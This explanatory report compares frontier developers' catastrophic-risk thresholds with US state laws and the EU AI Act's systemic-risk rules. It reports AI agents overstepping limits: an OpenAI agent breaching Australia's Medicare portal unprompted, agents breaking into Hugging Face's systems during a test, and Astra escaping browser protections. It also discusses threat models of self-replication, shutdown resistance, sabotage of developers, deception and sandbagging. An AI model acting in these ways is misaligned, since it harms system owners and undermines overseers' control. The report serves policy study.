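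For Astra, OpenAI considered three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. The financial intrusion might cause far less damage than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also considered attacks that Astra might start without a user's request.

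The Critical level first affected a model's development in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Before reaching a firm conclusion, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

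Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown both to the threshold and to an incident shortly before it, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

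OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The most persuasive evidence came from experiments in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. In one, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections and run commands on the computer. That version of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual defences, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, it gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

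Other evidence was weaker or suggested less capability. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thinks it may have remembered some of them from training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another it recalled. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI does not say how many or how hardened they must be. Astra succeeded against two major targets in OpenAI's own experiments, so calling the model Critical was a cautious judgment.

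It is less clear that OpenAI followed its framework's instructions for the Critical level. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it halted only part of Astra's development. On a generous reading, OpenAI complied by specifying the safeguards on 7 August and stopping the work that fell short of them. But it had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and on 18 August it still described a revision as future work.

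OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. In tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an attack. The version for approved defenders completed 92%, because defenders use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first.

Anthropic's table has no cyber row. If Anthropic built a model with Astra's abilities, the model's hacking ability alone would not cross any of the four thresholds. Anthropic could still discuss the danger in its periodic risk reports, which must cover the scenarios in the table and may add others. Hacking skill could also help a model commit the sabotage that one of the table's rows covers.

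### Manipulation

Of the three companies, only Google has a threshold for manipulation. It applies to a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations as they interact with it. The resulting harm must be additional and severe. Google does not specify in its framework whether these situations are elections, financial panics or something else, so this scenario is much less complete than the biological ones.

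Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and says the research behind it is at an early stage. It expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than harm from other sources, and thinks society can defend itself in other ways. It therefore advises against security measures that would substantially hinder innovation.

OpenAI had a persuasion category until 2025, when it decided the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing and pointed to the old Critical level, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. Persuasion that powerful could plausibly cause severe harm, whatever the effects of ordinary propaganda.

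### Autonomous replication

Some of the earliest thresholds concerned a model that copies itself to computers outside its developer's control, obtains money or computing power to keep running, and resists attempts to shut it down. This scenario doesn't require a human attacker, though OpenAI also includes cases where someone instructs the model to do all this.

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation that triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which called for further tests and faster preparation but did not automatically require stronger protections. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication at the original level would not justify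 those protections. The current table has no row for replication.

OpenAI's history is similar. Its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), treated replication as part of a broader category called "model autonomy". In 2025 OpenAI split that category into three. Self-improvement became a tracked category with High and Critical levels, while replication and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) became research categories. OpenAI said the threat models for those two were not yet mature enough for tracking but might become so.

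OpenAI also defines replication narrowly. The model must be able to cause severe harm by surviving, growing and committing crimes, without using an ability that another category already tracks. A model that escaped by exploiting unknown security flaws would therefore come under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but a real escape would probably involve hacking, so the replication category may cover little.

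Google's current framework has no replication level. It mentions the danger of a model stealing its own weights only as an additional reason for good security.

### Sabotage and stealth

On loss of control, Anthropic now focuses mostly on a different scenario, in which the AI system stays where it is and sabotages its developer's work. The relevant threshold concerns heavily relied-upon systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. Such a system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

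Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by AI models to arise mainly inside AI companies in the near term. A model that writes code and analyses test results could influence how its successors are trained, or distort the evidence about whether they are safe. Later, the same danger could arise in governments. The sabotage need not kill anyone when it happens, because the harm is that it makes a disaster more likely years later.

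This threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on its abilities. The same model might be below it as a customer-service chatbot but above it when doing research with access to the company's code. Anthropic doesn't need evidence that a model has bad intentions, because the threshold concerns what the model could do if its training had given it a dangerous goal, deliberately or by accident. At first, a developer might show that its models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which usually means sabotage that nobody notices. As models improve, Anthropic expects that developers will have to rely on access restrictions, internal monitoring, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive.

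Google has a tracked level, meaning one that covers harm below the severe scale, with a similar purpose. A model reaches it when its understanding of its own situation and its ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the danger, including from internal uses such as automated AI research or work on security systems. Google reserves its higher levels in this area for models that speed up AI research, so its worst loss-of-control scenarios all involve that ability.

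OpenAI has no separate threshold for sabotage. It studies deception, attempts to undermine safeguards, and deliberate underperformance on tests as research categories. Cybersecurity is the only area where its High level requires protections against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's or users' intentions. Cyber capabilities matter here because a model able to break out of its restricted environment or disable monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but expressed particular concern about relying on the cyber threshold to trigger these protections.

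### AI that speeds up AI research

The thresholds for automated research mostly describe a capability that can cause harm indirectly, by speeding up other threats. If a model improves AI training methods, its successors may acquire abilities in biology, hacking or deception before anyone has tested for them or prepared safeguards. In the terms used earlier, faster research can raise the probability *p* of many scenarios at once and lower *r*, the share of the loss that precautions prevent.

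Google calls automated research a risk factor for several paths to severe harm, and OpenAI worries that such research would make its oversight methods inadequate. Anthropic makes the same argument but adds a more direct danger, that sudden progress in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Its threshold covers research in these fields, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits current systems best.

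Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those people cost. The second is that AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons probably related to the automation of research.

The second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That progress must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

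Doubling the rate of AI progress squares the yearly improvement rather than doubling it, because improvements in AI multiply. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in computing power. Two normal years would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, and progress at double the rate would bring that in one year.

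Doubling researchers' productivity might not have this effect. Some research has to wait for computing power, for instance, so twice as much work may produce less than twice as much progress.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only compensated for a slowdown, because progress might just be continuing on trend. Suppose that yearly progress would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold without AI tools, and that the tools keep it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, since 3 × 3 = 9, but progress is no faster than before. Not counting this case makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but it also means that researchers could become heavily dependent on AI without crossing the threshold under the second test.

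OpenAI's Critical level requires a bigger acceleration: AI must produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. A superhuman AI researcher would also qualify, so OpenAI might be able to act before the acceleration showed up in its results. A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

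OpenAI placed Astra below High in September 2026. One of OpenAI's tests required the model to fix 41 real errors from the company's research experiments that had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI said was below its threshold. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

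Google sets two levels for the danger that AI will speed up AI research. At the lower level, AI has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, though Google does not put a number on "substantially". At the higher level, a model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. Google can use its actual research progress as evidence, as well as test scores. It argues that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, whereas an attacker might try much harder than Google's testers to get dangerous help from a model.

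Anthropic admits that its threshold has been hard to define in practical terms. It revised the test in April 2026 and again in July, and it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding precautions might be sensible. Because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one, the company could declare the threshold crossed based on a forecast. Outsiders might struggle to check that forecast, since the policy allows Anthropic to redact details of its training methods from its published risk reports.

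Anthropic's policy does not automatically require a pause when a model crosses the threshold. It does require at least one outside reviewer to examine any risk report on such a model if the public version omits important information. The company also plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and to fund ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It has promised to delay development if it cannot make a strong case for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If every competitor that will soon have a comparable model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic has also promised to delay its work as needed until it matches their protections.

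## Catastrophic harm as defined in California and New York law

Developers define most of their thresholds by what a model can do, whereas California and New York define the harm and leave companies to work out which capabilities could lead to it. The two states now use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrower in most respects than the one in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

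### Critical harm in SB 1047

The legislature passed that bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in August 2024. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists four kinds:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
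- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

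The bill set no minimum number for mass casualties, and its weapons category set no minimum for damage. A radiological device that killed nobody but closed a port for years could therefore have counted only under the last category.

The crime category was wide, covering any offence in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If an AI system running a chemical plant ignored an obvious leak and hundreds of people died, the disaster could have been a critical harm, because a human operator who did the same might be guilty of manslaughter. An earlier draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), covered only serious or violent felonies. Under that draft, a court would have compared the model with a human who had the state of mind that the crime requires. The final bill gave no such guidance, so a court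 would have had to decide what it means for a model to act recklessly.

The last category is a residual clause, and its drawback was uncertainty. The phrase "comparable severity" indicates how bad a harm must be, but not which kinds of harm are covered. Developers had good reason to want that clarified, because the penalties were large. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a developer whose model caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent risk to public safety could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for repeat offences.

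### Why the governor vetoed it

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to how it selected models. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

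The complaint about settings fits some scenarios better than others. A system's mistakes are much more likely to kill someone if a hospital relies on it. But an attacker can seek help with a weapon from a general chatbot that its developer released for homework and emails.

Newsom did not object to any of the four kinds of harm. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

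After the veto he convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. He signed the act in September 2025 even though it, too, covers only models above a computing threshold. The duties had changed far more than the method of selecting models. Legislators dropped the requirements for a shutdown mechanism, for safety measures before training began, and for annual independent audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure.

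### Catastrophic risk in SB 53, element by element

SB 53 replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", and most of the act depends on that term. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about those risks. The act also protects safety staff from retaliation if they warn of a specific and substantial danger from such a risk. These provisions don't apply to dangers outside the definition.

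The text in AGORA requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but defines neither word. Because the definition covers risks, a company has to judge before any harm occurs whether a disaster is likely enough to matter, and the legislature set no probability threshold. A developer that estimates the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 10,000 cannot tell from the act whether that risk is material.

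The developer's work on the model must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its main cause. That work can be developing, storing, using or deploying the model, so the act can apply to a model that never leaves the company.

The possible harm must also involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damaged or lost. Deaths and serious injuries apparently count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If it did, a modest attack on a company could pass the $1 billion threshold simply because investors panicked.

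Under the act, a catastrophic risk requires both harm on a specified scale and certain conduct by the model. A model that evades its developer's control therefore poses a catastrophic risk only if harm on that scale could foreseeably follow. Some summaries give the impression that either part is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, puts 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in the same list as help with weapons and evasion of control, with "or" between the items.

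The harm must also arise from "a single incident", another term the act does not define. The deaths can presumably occur over many months if they have one origin, so an epidemic that begins with one release of a virus would qualify. It is less clear whether a long series of smaller harms would. In July 2025 the draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). By September legislators had removed "scheme" and "course of conduct". Courts often take a deletion like this as evidence that legislators meant to exclude what the words covered, though it isn't conclusive. SB 1047 had no single-incident rule, and its cyberattack category expressly included a series of attacks.

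There is a reasonable case for requiring that the deaths come from a single incident. A product with hundreds of millions of users will eventually play some part in more than 50 deaths, as cars and kitchen knives do. Without the requirement, a law meant for catastrophes might cover every popular product. But the requirement also excludes a fault that kills people one at a time, even if the total is enormous and the developer could have fixed it after the first death.

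Lastly, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons category expressly covers a model that helps a human attacker. SB 1047 also covered precise instructions for a cyberattack, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The list of crimes is also shorter. Murder normally requires malice, so the negligent system at the chemical plant might no longer qualify, even if it killed many people.

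The evasion category covers any kind of harm that a model does after evading control, provided that the harm is large enough and comes from a single incident. SB 1047 had no category like this, although its residual clause might have covered the same events.

### Three exclusions

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answers by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same ones. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but only for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get. SB 53 drops that condition, so a method in an obscure journal may count as publicly accessible even if few people could find it.

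How much this exclusion covers depends on what "form" means. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted a search engine, which might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can combine such information and guide the user through making one. On that view, step-by-step guidance differs in form from the separate papers it draws on, and the novice's biological attack still falls within the definition.

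The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, but not of state or foreign governments. SB 1047 had no such exclusion. The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

### The missing residual clause

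SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's "other grave harms" clause, so a risk can qualify as catastrophic only if it involves one of the three items on the law's list. The July 2025 draft, which listed four dangerous capabilities, had already omitted the clause.

A closed list makes a developer's duties easier to predict, but predictability mattered more under SB 1047, which could have stopped a company from releasing its product. Under SB 53, a residual clause would mainly have required companies to explain how they look for unlisted grave dangers, a subject most frameworks barely cover.

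The act's yearly review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which concern who is subject to the act. The department has no duty to consider whether the list of harms under "catastrophic risk" is still right, though the legislature can amend the list at any time.

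### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the governor signed that December, defined a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to result from a CBRN weapon or from criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention. The act had no residual clause, but it did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and its crime category was about as wide as SB 1047's.

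New York's original definition was stricter about causation than California's. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer could have argued that terrorism is never a "probable" consequence of releasing a chatbot, even when it is foreseeable. California requires only a foreseeable and material risk.

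When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", Davis Wright Tremaine reports. She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeals the original text and adopts California's definition almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement, the exclusions and the rule about share values.

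| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first signed | SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million, except for weapons | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes |
| Help with CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, if expert-level |
| Help with cyberattacks | Precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure | Possibly, as aiding a crime | Not listed |
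| Acts by the model | Crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Evading control | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Residual clause | Yes | No | No |

New York has more ways than California to identify when its list of catastrophic harms is out of date. From January 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report recommending any updates to the act, which could include adding another kind of harm. The office can also make rules to carry out the act, and can consider requiring companies to report or publish more information. It probably couldn't use its rulemaking power to add a fourth category to the legislature's definition, but it might be able to ask companies about dangers outside the existing three.

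### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but as of early December 2026 it had not passed a law overriding these. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Federal pressure on state AI laws has so far come mostly from the executive branch. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York acts possible prime targets. The White House then asked Congress to legislate. In March, Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported that its proposals included a rule that states should not regulate AI development. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state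 AI laws to the extent they conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, is the bill that matters most for the definition of harm. As first written, it would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared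 Committee this Summer* (2026) also describes a proposal from the same two representatives for a three-year pre-emption of state laws on how companies build AI models. A Utah legislator who opposes the proposal called three years "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

Democrats take control of both houses in January, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), states may still move faster than Congress.

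The FRONTIER Act's definition resembles California's. The July version keeps the single-incident requirement and the $1 billion figure but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the weapons category, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). If Congress enacted this definition alongside a rule preserving more protective state laws, someone would have to decide which law is more protective when each covers something the other omits.

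### Hard cases

The answers below are interpretations of SB 53's wording and do not rest on any court or agency ruling. They assume the model is large enough for the act to apply. Since the act defines catastrophic risk, the question in each case is whether a foreseeable risk of that event would have met the definition.

| Case | Harm large enough? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
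| Binance theft | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Medicare breach | No | Yes | Probably |
| 60 deaths after separate conversations | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| $1.1 billion fraud in separate conversations | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Power-grid attack that humans direct | Yes | Yes | No |

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's investigators, the hackers had prepared for months, and that their preparation included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

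The loss is more than six times the act's figure, and cryptocurrency is presumably intangible property. The theft was probably one incident despite the long preparation. The model's conduct is harder to fit to the definition, because theft counts only when a model commits it without meaningful human oversight, and here people seem to have planned and run the operation. "Evading" control more naturally describes something the model does than something thieves do to it, though someone might argue that the hijacked tool had evaded the control of Binance, its user.

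Material contribution is also uncertain. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. If the thieves could have managed without the tool, its contribution may have been minor. That assessment would change if investigators found that the tool had chosen and made the transfers on its own. Under SB 1047, a prosecutor could at least have tried to use the residual clause, although a theft from an exchange does not fit easily under "public safety and security".

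In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor.

If nobody was meaningfully supervising the agent, the breach looks like a cyberattack of the listed kind, but its minor effects are far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because an agent that breaks into a health portal unprompted might one day break into a system whose failure kills people. OpenAI would then have to address that risk in its framework.

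OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach to California. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking into someone else's computers meets neither description, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI. The reporting rules in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act fit the breach much better. Both covered a model that autonomously did something other than what its user requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. New York would have required a report within 72 hours.

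Suppose a chatbot encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves, and 60 of them die over a year after separate conversations. The death toll meets the definition's threshold, and the risk is plainly foreseeable after the first few deaths. But the deaths must arise from a single incident, and here there are 60. A lawyer could argue that the single incident was the release of a faulty version of the model, but the incident has to involve the model doing something on the definition's list, and releasing the model is the developer's act. The chatbot's conduct is another obstacle, because the list includes murder, but California treats deliberately encouraging a suicide as a separate crime.

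SB 1047 might have covered these deaths. Encouraging suicide is a crime under California's Penal Code, the bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and 60 deaths could plausibly count as "mass casualties". The original RAISE Act would not have covered them, because it required 100 casualties.

If a model, acting on its own, tricked a million people out of $1,100 each, the total loss would be $1.1 billion. That loss is large enough, and theft by false pretences is on the list, so whether the fraud meets the definition depends on whether a million conversations count as a single incident. A court might accept that they do if they all followed from one plan. But legislators deleted the word "scheme", among others, which would naturally describe such a plan.

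A cyberattack that humans direct at every step is outside the definition, because the cyberattack category requires the absence of meaningful human oversight. For example, attackers might use a model to write code that shuts down a region's power grid in winter, killing 200 people, but choose the target, check each piece of code and start each step themselves. The attack would not qualify, even though the harm is large enough and comes from one incident, and the model's contribution may have been indispensable. If the same people had used the model's expert help to make a nerve agent, the weapons category would have applied no matter how closely they supervised the model.

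It is also unclear how much supervision counts as "meaningful". In OpenAI's tests of its Astra model, experts watched without offering ideas while the model broke out of a browser's protections. If criminals watched an attack in the same way, a developer could argue that humans had supervised it, even though the model had done all the technical work. SB 1047 would have avoided this problem for attacks on critical infrastructure, because it counted attacks for which a model gave precise instructions as well as attacks by the model itself. The FRONTIER Act might also avoid it, if a court accepted that the code was a "cyber weapon" and that the model's help was not publicly available elsewhere.

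## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act covers a much broader range of harms than the California and New York laws. It requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to deal with "systemic risk", a term that can cover an epidemic, a manipulated election or mass discrimination, with no minimum number of deaths. The voluntary Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, narrows this scope. Signatories must always assess four risks, and they initially decide which others count as systemic.

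### An open definition with one narrow condition

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, from the developer to the businesses that build on its model and then to their customers.

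The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers several harms that the American state laws leave out. It does not require a single incident, so the 60 deaths after a chatbot encouraged self-harm in separate conversations could count as a harm to public health. The power-grid attack that people direct at every step could count as a harm to public security.

The narrow condition is that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a much older chatbot would have encouraged self-harm just as readily, a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to such capabilities and is therefore not systemic. A critic could reply that people confide in the newest chatbots because they are so capable. The Act does not explain how closely a risk must be linked to these capabilities,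 and much of the later dispute over the Code was about this question.

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. (Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own.) It also lists dangers that international approaches had already identified, including CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, self-replicating models, harmful bias, disinformation and invasion of privacy. The examples are expressly not exhaustive, so the recital leaves room for other risks, much like a residual clause.

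Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by the computation used in training, to evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them against attack. The article does not rank systemic risks, so a developer working from the Act alone would have to decide how much effort to spend on pandemics and how much on privacy.

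### Appendix 1 and the four specified risks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) classifies risks by type, nature and source in an appendix. It also names four risks that signatories must always assess.

The Code takes its five types of risk from the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples of these risks cover more than the recital's. They include public mental health, freedom of expression, the environment, non-human welfare, concentration of power, intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

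A risk's nature has essential and contributing characteristics. The three essential ones repeat the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Since a risk needs all three, they form an eligibility filter. The six contributing characteristics are less strict. They ask whether the risk

- grows with the model's capabilities;
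- grows with its reach;
- can materialise faster than people can respond;
- can set off other risks;
- is hard to reverse;
- allows a few people or events to do disproportionate damage.

None of the six is compulsory, so a signatory could not dismiss the slow erosion of institutions merely because it is slow. A definition limited to sudden harms would allow that.

The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as discriminatory bias) and 13 other factors, such as access to tools, the number of users and weak security, as sources of risk. The list is not exhaustive. Some of these sources are separate threats in the developers' own policies. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threshold for automated AI research, while the Code treats it as a possible source of risk and as one way of losing control of a model.

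The four specified risks are broader than their counterparts in California's SB 53, and none has a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Difference from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making them easier or more damaging | Includes accidents, and help below expert level |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No mass-casualty event has to follow |
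| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | Includes attacks that people direct |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Not on California's list |

The manipulation entry affects developers most visibly. Of the three leading companies, only Google has a threshold for manipulation in its own policy, but all three have signed the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore need a measurable limit for manipulation in the framework they give to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Anthropic also needs one for hacking, which is missing from its own table of thresholds.

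### Duties for the four risks and for all others

For each of the four risks, a signatory must write scenarios of how the harm might come about. It gathers outside information, runs state-of-the-art tests on the model, and models how the model could lead to the harm. It then estimates the harm's probability and severity. After release, it monitors how people use the model and what goes wrong. It must also divide the risk into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached.

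A signatory can proceed with a model only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it has to add protections and repeat the assessment, and may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It must complete the whole process at least once before placing a model on the market, and give the AI Office a report on the results.

To decide which other risks are systemic, the signatory lists candidates from the five types, using the appendix's examples, records of past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office, and examines the nature and sources of each. It then treats any risk it identifies as systemic in nearly the same way as the four.

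| Step | The four specified risks | Any other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does it count as systemic? | Always | The signatory decides after a structured search |
| Scenarios, tests, modelling and estimates | Required | Required if it counts |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Measurable capability tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk |
| Power to block a release | Yes | Yes, if it counts |

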